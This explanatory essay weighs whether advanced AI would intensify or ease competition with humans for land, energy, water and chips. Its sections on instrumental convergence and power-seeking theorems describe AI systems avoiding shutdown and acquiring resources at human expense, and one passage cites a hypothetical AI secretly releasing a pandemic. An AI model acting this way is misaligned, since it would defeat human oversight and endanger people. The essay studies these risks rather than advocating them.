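# Whether advanced AI reduces or intensifies human–machine rivalry over resources

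## What it means for humans and machines to compete for resources

Artificial intelligence needs physical resources. Its chips need silicon and electricity, data centers need land and cooling, and robots need metal. People also need land, energy and metal. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how more capable AI will affect competition for these resources. Some expect it to produce so much that humans and machines will have little to compete over. Others expect it to become a powerful new competitor for resources that people already depend on. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about as much as people can across most kinds of work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

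A resource is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. Land and electricity are rival. A field under a data center, for example, can't grow wheat. A mathematical proof or a vaccine formula is not rival, because any number of people can use it at once. AI can produce nonrival goods such as proofs, designs and software, and a better design can help people get more from each acre or kilowatt-hour. But the machines that do this work use rival resources, including chips and power.

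A machine can compete with people for resources whether or not it has feelings, because competition depends on what it does. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, accordingly uses an AI's "preferences" as shorthand for what the system reliably does. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, allows the machine side to be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a company made up of different AIs. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni points out, the party facing everyone else is the group of people who control it. The rivalry is then between people, some of them far better equipped than others.

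### Bidding, dividing and fighting

In a market, competing for resources means bidding for the same goods. Whoever will pay more gets them, and the price rises for everyone else. This can do serious damage even when nobody threatens anybody. The economics writer Noah Smith gives two examples in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households in the area short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions. In both places, the market sent local resources to richer people far away. Smith fears that AI's owners could similarly bid up the price of energy until most people could no longer afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

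Two parties can also divide a total between them by agreement. Each side's share then depends on its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. Suppose 100 units are at stake, and without a deal humans would get 10 and the AI 60, with the other 30 going to waste. If the two are equally strong bargainers and value every unit alike, the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, splits the 30 evenly. Humans get 25 and the AI gets 75, so both gain from the deal. But if humans had 40 before the AI existed, this peaceful and efficient agreement still leaves them poorer than they were. These invented figures illustrate Mohseni's point that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which need not match the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off humans were before advanced AI existed.

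Economic growth does not by itself end competition for resources, because humans can still lose if their share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and humans get 80 percent of them. If AI raises output to 10,000 units while the human share falls to 0.5 percent, humans have 50 units instead of 80. They would break even with a share of 0.8 percent, and with 2 percent they would have 200 units. Knowing only that output grew, or only that the human share fell, is therefore not enough to tell whether people became richer or poorer.

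Total output may also be the wrong thing to measure, because people could have plenty of software and still be unable to afford a place to live. Suppose humans keep 1 percent of the 10,000 units. That is 100 units, a quarter more than the 80 they had before. But if the supply of land has stayed fixed and its price has risen a hundredfold along with output, those 100 units buy one eightieth of the land that 80 units used to buy.

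Fighting, unlike bidding and dividing, destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. Goldstein defines war as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that a party fights to achieve some goal, and observes that most conflicts never become wars. War kills people, wrecks infrastructure and diverts resources from civilian uses to weapons. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both that the parties' interests were opposed and why they failed to find a bargain that would have spared them these losses.

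The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of how two parties can make themselves worse off. Each side does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual betrayal. For example, each might get 3 points if both show restraint and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If they play once and each chooses their best move, both betray and get 1 point each.

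Repeating the game can lead the players to show restraint if they care enough about the future. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent values the next period compared with the present one. At 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 90 today. If the game above goes on indefinitely, and one betrayal ends cooperation for good, restraint is worthwhile for players whose discount factor is at least 0.5. The two camps disagree about, among other things, whether humans and AI would face a game with payoffs like these.

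### The two positions

Writers who expect relations to stay good give different reasons, and Smith's is trade. Even if AI outdoes people at every task, well-paid work may remain for them, because the amount of AI is limited and it is more valuable in other uses (economists call this comparative advantage). Smith first made this argument in a 2024 essay. Reposting it in 2026, Smith stressed that such work is possible rather than guaranteed, and that laws may be needed to keep data centers from using up too much land and energy. Smith's tone has also darkened. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, was "not very afraid" that superintelligence would destroy humanity, while granting that no known law of the universe rules it out. Two months later, Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, compared life alongside AI to sleeping next to a tiger.

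Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, also relies on trade but adds law. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that the world is not zero-sum, so AIs that do not share human goals could still benefit people by selling their labor and buying what they want. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) applies this argument to an AI that cares only about making paperclips. He argues that if it has the right to own property and sign contracts, it will get more paperclips by buying and manufacturing them than by theft, which could get it shut down. The example assumes an AI of roughly human capability.

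Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues mainly from human control of AI and hardly at all from abundance. He told TIME in January 2024 that AI systems, however smart, will be "subservient to us" because people set their goals. In a social media post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he extended the argument to resources, saying that nobody designs AI to fight for the things humans need. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that he still held this view in February 2026, when he said machines would want domination only if people hardwired it into them.

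In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. This is a forecast of total supply, and Altman has been less sure about how that supply will be shared. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that capitalism has depended on something of a balance of power, and that societies used to managing scarcity must quickly learn to manage abundance. He also doesn't treat the problem of giving AI the right goals as solved. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's summary of the essay, *Sam Altman envisions the Gentle Singularity* (2025), includes his warning that a small misalignment can do great harm once hundreds of millions of people use the system.

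People who expect conflict start with what an AI would need to reach its goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable enough system, even one built only to win at chess, would try to acquire resources and avoid being turned off unless its designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both papers describe tendencies, and neither claims that war must follow.

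In the 2024 essay *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI that can always use more resources has no motive to leave people their share, even when there is plenty elsewhere.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, fits this camp least well. Mohseni summarizes Hinton as saying, at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, that AI will replace humanity unless it feels something like a mother's concern for her child. For Hinton, then, the outcome depends more on what the AI cares about than on scarcity.

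Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what humans want. Mohseni writes it as a number α between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times the output of its own goal plus α times the human payoff. At α = 0, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for something they provide, and at α = 1 there is no conflict.

LeCun and Hinton could both accept this formula. They disagree about whether people can reliably make α high, and LeCun assumes that they can when he says "we set their goals." Developers do not write a goal into a modern AI system. Goldstein explains that the system acquires one indirectly in training, that the reward may not match what the designers meant, and that a goal that fits the training environment may conflict with their intentions elsewhere. Google DeepMind keeps lists of such failures, which had almost 100 entries when Goldstein wrote. These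 failures make it hard to take human control of AI goals for granted, though they do not establish that a future system will become humanity's rival.

### Why different goals lead to the same resources

The case for expecting conflict rests largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An agent with a goal favors some states of the world over others. To bring those about, it must continue to exist and have energy, matter, computing power and time to act. These means aren't specific to any one goal. Electricity, for example, is as useful to a system that proves theorems as to one that sells shoes. Agents with unrelated goals therefore have reason to want the same resources, and when a resource is rival, whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the others.

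*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes one agent that wants all things to be red and another that wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two agents are probably at odds. So even if LeCun is right that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, that does not answer Omohundro, because the red agent has no wish to rule over anyone but still needs energy.

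Alexander Turner and four coauthors proved a mathematical result related to the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simple example illustrates the idea. An agent stands before two doors. The left door leads to a single final state, and the right door leads to a hallway from which the agent can reach any one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the right door. So for three quarters of the possible goals, the best policy is to go right, even though none of those goals includes a reward for having options.

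The theorem extends this to a broad class of environments with certain symmetries. In these environments, keeping options available is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" means at least half of the ways of shuffling any given reward function across the states. Shutdown typically leaves an agent in one state with no further choices, so the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids it.

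The proof assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely and a policy that is exactly optimal, whereas training yields policies well short of optimal. The result about heading for larger sets of final states also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, which corresponds to a discount factor approaching 1. An agent that heavily discounts the future might take a decent reward nearby and ignore the hallway. The count of reward functions treats all shufflings alike, but training favors some goals over others. The model also contains only one agent, with no humans from whom it could take anything. The theorem supports the claim that options are useful for most goals, but it doesn't show which goals AI systems will have or whether they will gain their options at human expense.

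Grace disputes an earlier step in the thesis. The argument works best for an agent that ranks every possible outcome by one consistent standard and takes any opportunity to do better. No physical system can fully do this, because the calculation is intractable. Real systems fall somewhere between a thermostat and that ideal. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if in the hallway, move north". It would keep the house tidy without ever looking for strange new ways to do so, let alone for more electricity. An AI might likewise use plans and forecasts to make Walmart profitable without trying to turn the universe to that end. Buyers may even prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules. Grace also notes that even a true maximizer has little reason to acquire everything if its goals are easily satisfied or concern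 only the near future.

How reassuring this is depends on where AI systems end up on the range. Grace concedes that humans, who may not be very far along it, are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. In one of the essay's hopeful scenarios, buyers mostly want systems that transform inputs in a known way, without trying to bring anything about. Later events count against that scenario. In February 2026, Smith described AI agents taking over much of software engineering, although human engineers still checked the code, and predicted that AI would act on its own for longer and longer stretches. Such agents pursue the tasks people give them, which does not make them maximizers of the kind the argument needs but does remove the simplest reason to think the question will never come up.

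Even an AI that is purely a maximizer may do better by buying a resource than by seizing it. Instrumental convergence alone gives an AI reason to bid for resources, but predicting violence requires a further assumption about its power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* finds this assumption in the classic analyses, which rely heavily on AIs being able to take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Without it, an AI has to weigh the possible gains against the chance of failure, and the choice is much less clear. Barnett's paperclip maker stays honest for that reason. A commenter on the essay replied that the same logic applies to illegal acts: if owning property yields more paperclips, then owning property and secretly releasing a pandemic might yield more still. The commenter granted that such an AI might get caught, but thought that many AIs could rationally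 take the risk.

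## Whether the supply of resources would grow faster than AI's demand for them

An AI puts less pressure on people when resources are plentiful, whether it buys them or steals them. Writers who expect plenty point out that the usable amount of a natural resource depends on knowledge. For example, people used uranium mostly to color glass until physicists learned to split its atoms. An AI that knows more could therefore increase the supply of resources as well as the demand for them.

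### How intelligence enlarges supply

*Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) lists several ways science can relieve a shortage: finding new deposits, extracting more from known ones, developing substitutes, and using materials more efficiently. New energy sources would also help, partly because cheap energy makes other resources easier to get. A ton of copper comes from about 200 tons of rock. Crushing that rock takes far more energy than the chemical processing does, so miners could work poorer ores if power were cheaper.

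In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. A more technical essay in the same project, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, examines the limits on energy. It focuses on energy payback time, which is how long a power source must run to produce the energy used to build it. For today's sources this is around a year. Binder designs a stripped-down solar grid that lasts one year instead of the usual twenty-five and has a payback time of about ten days. After accounting for delays and the factories that would build the grid, he concludes that it could double in size every ten days to a month. The design relies on abundant robot labor and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so this is an estimate of what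 physics and engineering allow, not a forecast.

At 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, such a grid would need more iodine and cesium than known reserves contain. Binder answers that producers could extract iodine from seawater and that other cell designs could probably do without cesium. Copper looks like a harder problem. He writes that it would run short only once panels covered most of the world's land, but his own figures suggest that engineers would need a substitute well before then. A grid of 1,000 terawatts would take 884 million of the 980 million tons in known reserves. Even 1,500 million tons, a total that includes deposits not yet worth mining, would run out with panels on less than a third of the land.

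Using less energy per ton offers smaller gains. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal, and Binder reports that the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice that minimum. Decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Halving the energy per ton would offset one doubling of output, or one year's growth in an economy that doubles yearly.

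Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue for optimism in *The Industrial Explosion* on the grounds that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people got around them with efficiency, substitutes and better mining. They add that the human body is a capable physical worker made of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Robots could in principle be made of such elements too, which would leave energy as the final limit. A commenter on the paper replied that nothing has ever put a hard cap on economic growth, since the economy is still growing. The record therefore doesn't show that raw materials are less of a constraint than anything else, and shortages may have slowed growth without stopping it.

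### The record of commodity prices

Prices are a more direct test, because a raw material tends to get more expensive when demand outgrows supply. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) describes a bet on this made in 1980 by the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and a period of ten years. Simon would pay Ehrlich any increase in their inflation-adjusted price, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. The prices of all five metals fell, so Ehrlich paid Simon.

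Simon was lucky in the choice of decade. Kiel and colleagues reran the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007, putting equal money into the five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of these bets, and the period from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him. He would also have won 59 percent of bets lasting 25 years. But the periods overlap heavily, so the 98 bets provide only about ten decades of separate evidence. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues quote looked at whole decades and found that Simon would have won five out of ten, as well as a bet over the whole century. *Better lucky than good* (2022) analyzes the bet as a financial trade and finds that Ehrlich, with a carefully chosen mix of metals, should win more often than not.

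Five metals are also a small sample. Jacks (2019), in *From Boom to Bust*, studied a much wider range of commodities, including grains, meat and fuels, and found a modest rise in real prices since 1950. Jacks's update, which covers 42 commodities, found that real prices in 2023 were 41 percent higher than in 1900, 47 percent higher than in 1950 and 16 percent higher than in 1975. Kirchner, using the same index to 2024, finds it below its 1980 level. The results probably differ because prices climbed in the late 1970s, so a bet that started in 1980 favored Simon.

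Over the past 75 years, supply nearly kept pace with a large rise in demand. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that the world economy grew 14-fold and energy demand sixfold in that time. Commodity prices rose by only about half. World population slightly more than tripled, so average income grew about fourfold and now buys nearly three times as much raw material as in 1950.

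AI might not repeat this history. The people whose demand pushed prices up also had rising incomes, whereas machines could push prices up without raising anyone's wages. The history also doesn't cover land, which is not among Jacks's 42 commodities.

### Land, sites and time

Technology can get more out of land, by raising crop yields or stacking floors, but it can't increase the Earth's land area. Good sites are even scarcer, since few plots lie beside a deep harbor or near both a large river and a city. Land also limits energy. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with solar panels, leaving none for crops or houses, would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 300 times what people use now. If solar supply started at today's total energy use and doubled every year, it would reach that limit in just over eight years.

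Delays in supply matter because people can't postpone eating or keeping warm. In *From boom to bust*, Jacks finds that commodity prices fall back to or below their trend once producers have added capacity, but this can take many years. The most recent cycle began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was only near its low point in 2023. Kirchner attributes the boom to China's industrialization.

AI could speed up the building of mines and power plants, but it could also raise demand faster than China did. Some delays would remain. In Binder's model, refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning. Delays matter because a power plant that opens in spring doesn't help a family that couldn't afford heating that winter.

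### How soon waste heat would become a limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines what happens to a planet whose energy use keeps growing exponentially. Rising temperatures first harm living things, and eventually the planet loses its liquid water.

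People use roughly 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The Energy Institute puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a DSHR's Blog post reporting on a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, puts the sunlight reaching Earth at 5.47 million exajoules a year, or about 173,000 terawatts. The planet reflects 30 percent of that and absorbs the remaining 121,000.

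One percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is about 1,200 terawatts, some 60 times present human energy use. Spread over the planet's surface, that is 2.4 watts per square meter, compared with 0.04 from waste heat today. Human activity, mainly through greenhouse gases, has already added roughly 2.7 watts per square meter, so waste heat at the 1 percent level would disturb the climate about as much as everything people have done to it so far.

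| Growth in energy use | Years until waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until it equals all absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (growth in 2025) | 250 | 520 |
| 2.4% a year (average of the past 75 years) | 175 | 370 |
| 3% a year | 140 | 300 |
| Doubling every year | 6 | 13 |

With yearly doubling, errors in the other inputs hardly change the timeline. If the climate could tolerate ten times as much heat as assumed here, reaching the limit would take just over three years longer. The growth rate matters much more. Binder's estimate of yearly doubling is for output, and energy use has grown more slowly than output in the past. If that pattern continued, the economy would reach the 1 percent mark in about nine years.

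Nachtrieb and Smith's paper, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculates that if energy use grew 15 percent a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Energy use would by then be about 22,000 times higher. DSHR's Blog takes the starting point to be the data centers' own consumption, but that is too small to produce this result. AI used about 0.05 terawatts in 2024, and 22,000 times that is only about 1,200 terawatts, or about 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Boiling the surface would take more heat than all of that sunlight. The 67-year figure follows only if all human energy use, including heating and transport, grows as fast as AI's has.

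The heat limit applies mainly to fossil fuels, fission and fusion, which release heat that wouldn't otherwise have warmed the planet. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. But by Binder's estimate, 1,200 terawatts of solar power would take a fifth of the world's land, an area about the size of Africa. So an economy on Earth could avoid the heat limit only by using more land. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. A 1,000-fold increase would require three times the power that solar panels on all the world's land would supply, and a 10,000-fold increase would require more than all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Growth on that scale would have to draw on resources beyond Earth.

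### When an AI would have enough

A sixtyfold increase in energy would be ample if AI needed only a fixed amount. A goal is satiable if, past some point, more resources stop helping. For example, an AI that only has to keep one warehouse cold needs a cooling unit, a power line and perhaps a spare generator. With an insatiable goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, more resources always help.

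Even a modest-sounding goal can create endless demand for resources. Grace imagines a series of ever better thermostats, all meant to keep a room at 68 degrees. The most capable one upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, presumably because each step makes the room slightly more likely to be at the right temperature.

Many human wants lie between these extremes, since more resources always help, but by less and less. A participant in *Superintelligence 17*, an online discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggested that many people value resources logarithmically, meaning that every doubling is worth the same. If they owned the Earth, they would care little about also owning the Moon. An AI that valued resources this way would gain as much by going from 1 to 2 percent of the world's resources as by going from 50 to 100 percent. Taking the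 last 1 percent from humans would be worth only about a seventieth of a doubling. By contrast, an AI whose success rises in direct proportion to its resources would value the last 1 percent as much as the first.

Whether an AI gains more from taking people's resources as it becomes more capable also depends on the shape of its goal. In Mohseni's model, an AI's output toward its goal is its capability multiplied by its resources. An AI that is 1,000 times as capable therefore gets 1,000 times as much from each unit, and gives up 1,000 times as much by leaving that unit to people. Mohseni's "premise of insatiable goals" is that this value rises without limit compared with what the unit is worth to humans. The premise fails if the goal is logarithmic, because the logarithm of capability times resources is the sum of their logarithms. More capability then adds the same amount whatever the AI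 owns, so the value of the last 1 percent of resources doesn't change. A goal can therefore be insatiable, in the sense that more always helps, without giving the AI an ever-growing incentive to take the human share.

Nobody knows what form the goals of future systems will take, or whether training will produce systems that maximize anything. Some theorists expect a system with inconsistent preferences to notice and repair them until it becomes a maximizer. Grace doubts this would reliably work. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tried to fix this by valuing oranges the same as pears, its preferences would still run in a circle. Grace also suspects that buyers may have little use for the long-term goals that would give a maximizer reason to accumulate resources, since people seldom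 plan a century ahead.

These doubts concern what the AI itself wants, but an AI with no wants of its own can still consume huge amounts of electricity if its owners are competing with one another. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, covers why competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back and why physical output matters for hard power. If one country's output stayed flat while a rival's doubled every year, the rival's economy would be 32 times its original size after five years.

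### Why greater efficiency may not reduce demand

When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In extreme cases, total consumption rises. William Stanley Jevons described such a case in 1865, when he argued that better steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If new chips do twice as much computing per kilowatt-hour and customers respond by ordering one and a half times as much computing, electricity use falls by a quarter. If they order three times as much, it rises by half.

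The Energy Institute's figures imply that the world now uses less than half as much energy per unit of output as it did 75 years ago, yet total use is six times as high. Even large savings per unit have not been enough to bring the total down. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, since population growth and rising incomes would have pushed energy use up anyway. New energy sources have also often added to old ones rather than replacing them. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* (2026) reports panelists' view that many countries are expanding renewable energy and fossil fuels together.

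The size of the rebound depends on how many wants remain unmet. Someone who already lights every room won't buy three times as many bulbs when bulbs get cheaper, but an AI with an open-ended goal always has another use for cheap power. Efficiency makes the supply go further, but it also lets such an AI do more with each kilowatt-hour and so afford to bid more for it.

### Copying digital workers until they earn only their running costs

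Demand can grow without limit even if no single AI is insatiable, because the number of AIs can grow. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that human populations tend to grow until food runs short. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson apply similar reasoning to digital workers, which owners could copy far faster than people have children. In Hanson's standard scenario, these workers are "ems", software emulations of human brains.

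The argument is that owners will keep adding digital workers as long as each new copy is profitable. Suppose a digital worker earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, including chips and electricity. Its owner makes $8 an hour, so the owner and its competitors have reason to run more copies. The copies compete for work, and pay falls until it reaches $2. If engineers then cut the running cost to 50 cents, copying resumes until pay falls to 50 cents. A person competing for the same work could earn less than it costs to stay alive.

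Expanding the supply of resources would only delay a shortage. One participant in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion suggested that settlers could spread through the universe faster than their numbers grew. Another replied that the space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. For example, if settlers expand steadily in all directions, the volume within reach grows eightfold between years 10 and 20, while a population that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold.

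The outcome for humans depends on what they own. When workers earn only their running costs, the rest of the income goes to whoever owns the capital, which includes the AI itself. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom expects this income to be very large, so people with capital would become very wealthy. Those without it would depend on charity or redistribution. On this argument, competition in markets would be fierce but need not be violent.

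Digital workers need chips to run on, so they can multiply only as fast as factories produce chips. This slows copying, but chipmakers have reason to keep producing as long as each new copy makes a profit. A government could also license copies and cap their number, but Bostrom's scenario assumes little regulation, and rival countries could go on copying if only one country imposed a cap.

Ownership rules could also keep demand from outgrowing resources. According to *Superintelligence 17*, population presses against the limits of its resources when newly created minds draw on a common pool. If creators must instead support new minds from their own funds, an owner who divides a fortune among ten copies leaves each with a tenth, while a neighbor who makes no copies keeps everything. The rule wouldn't stop copies from bidding up the price of the neighbor's food, though, and it would need lasting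 political support. A participant pointed out that once minds could copy themselves for money, societies would struggle to let everyone vote, let almost everyone reproduce and stop people from buying elections, all at the same time. A rich owner could pay for enough voters to bring back the common pool. Another participant thought people would respond by denying digital minds legal personhood.

### The share people need and its value to AI

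Growth could reduce what an AI gives up by meeting human needs, since those needs would take up a smaller share of a larger total. Mohseni accepts this but replies that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still loses something with every unit it leaves them. Its loss is the percentage of the total that humans need multiplied by the value of each percent to the AI. If human needs shrink from 10 percent to 1 percent while each percent becomes five times as valuable to the AI, it loses half as much as before by leaving people their share. If each percent becomes 100 times as valuable, it loses ten times as much.

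A larger total supply of resources doesn't necessarily reduce how much an AI gives up by leaving people enough to live on. In an economy ten times as large, the same food and housing take up a tenth of their former share, but each percent of the total contains ten times as much. For an AI whose success is proportional to its resources, the two changes cancel out. Abundance reduces what the AI gives up only if people come to need less in absolute terms, or if each additional unit adds less to the AI's success as its resources grow.

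People could get by on a much smaller share of some resources than of others. They now use energy equal to less than 0.02 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or less than one terawatt for everyone alive. But farming takes up more than a third of the world's land, and the total amount of land can't grow. Growing food in factories might free much of that area. Mohseni argues that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever it gets. Pressure on people over a given resource eases only if the share they need shrinks faster than the value of each percent to AI rises.

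## How data centers compete with people for electricity, water and chips today

AI already competes with people for electricity, but so far companies buy the power that AI systems use. These purchases therefore aren't evidence of what the systems themselves would want. They can still help show whether growing use of AI can raise households' costs while total supply grows.

### How much data centers use

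In June 2026 the United Nations University published an estimate of what it takes to power AI. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, looked at the water and land needed to generate the electricity as well as the electricity itself. Aczel and colleagues give these figures, in which a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours:

| Yearly use | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
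|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centers | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Electricity, AI only | about 90 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Water to generate power for all data centers | 4.5 trillion liters | 9.3 trillion liters |
| Land to generate power for all data centers | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² |

The 945 TWh covers every kind of data center, including those that stream video or store company records. AI's part reaches 378 TWh only if its share of the total doubles from 20 to 40 percent. The water and land figures cover power generation, including reservoirs and fuel extraction, but not the water that cools the servers or the land under the buildings. They are based on world averages, and the true figures vary with the source of the power. In Brazil, which relies on hydropower, generating a kilowatt-hour causes 77 percent less carbon pollution than the world average but takes nearly three times as much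 water and land.

Aczel and colleagues compare the 2030 figure of 9.3 trillion liters to the yearly domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, assuming a bare minimum of 20 liters per person a day. People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion liters of fresh water a year worldwide, so the 2030 figure is about 0.2 percent of that. The land comes to about 0.01 percent of the world's total.

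The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects almost the same electricity use in 2030 but starts from a higher figure for 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centers' use at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. The IEA's 2025 figure is probably the better one, because both organizations' numbers are consistent with about 415 TWh in 2024, and the IEA found that use grew 17 percent the following year, which gives 485 TWh. The IEA also expects AI-focused data centers to triple their use by 2030, whereas Aczel and colleagues' figures imply that AI's use will quadruple. These growth rates aren't directly comparable, because the IEA counts electricity used by AI-focused facilities rather than by AI work.

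These amounts are small on a world scale. Electricity use of 950 TWh a year averages about 0.11 terawatts, or around half a percent of all the energy people use now. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that world electricity use grew 3 percent in 2025, mostly because of industry, household appliances and commercial buildings. Data centers accounted for roughly a twelfth of the increase. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but data centers' electricity use keeps rising, partly because of the rebound effect and partly because newer applications, such as video and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

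Data centers matter more to people who live near them. Nearly half of the world's data centers are in the United States, and those in Virginia use over 20 percent of the state's electricity.

### How a large buyer changes a household's bill

Virginia belongs to PJM, the largest power market in the United States. Power Magazine reports that PJM serves 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. A new data center there can affect a household's bill through the price of energy, the price of keeping power plants in reserve, and the cost of new power lines.

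When data centers increase demand for electricity, energy prices change first. A grid operator uses the cheapest power plants before the more expensive ones, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Suppose plants that charge up to $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) can supply a region's homes and shops. If a new data center forces the operator to turn on a plant that charges $60, the price rises to $60 per MWh for everyone.

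Energy in PJM averaged $73 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up from $49 a year earlier, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. Data centers are unlikely to explain most of this rise, because energy cost $155 in January and $40 in March, and data centers were running in both months.

Data centers have a much clearer effect on capacity payments. Capacity is a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks, and the grid operator PJM buys it in advance through auctions. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. All the plants it accepts get the same price, so when supply is tight, a slightly higher forecast can raise the total cost sharply. Suppose PJM needs 95 units and can get them for $50 each, or $4,750 in total. If data centers raise the requirement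 to 100 units and the last few cost $300 each, PJM pays $300 for every unit. The total rises to $30,000, about six times as much for about 5 percent more capacity.

Monitoring Analytics estimated what PJM's auctions would have cost without data centers. In the auction PJM completed in July 2026, which covers the year from June 2028, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost. Over the last four auctions they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent. Not every customer pays these prices, because some utilities own power plants or have separate contracts with them.

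According to the same analysis, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, including energy, capacity and transmission, and would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity costs. If the utility passes all of the difference on, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $10 more each month. The true effect could be larger. Utility Dive (2026) reports a similar estimate for the first seven months of the year and notes that it doesn't include what data centers add to energy prices or transmission costs.

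PJM delivered 2.5 percent more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and each unit cost 50 percent more. Data centers caused only part of the price increase, but it shows that households can pay more even when supply grows. Most households pay the higher price and have less money for other things, while few go without power.

Data centers added $6.5 billion to the cost of the December 2025 capacity auction, and about $6.2 billion of that was for sites not yet built, Utility Dive reports. The forecasts of demand from these sites are unreliable. An article in RTO Insider warns that most projects with pending requests for a utility connection may never receive power.

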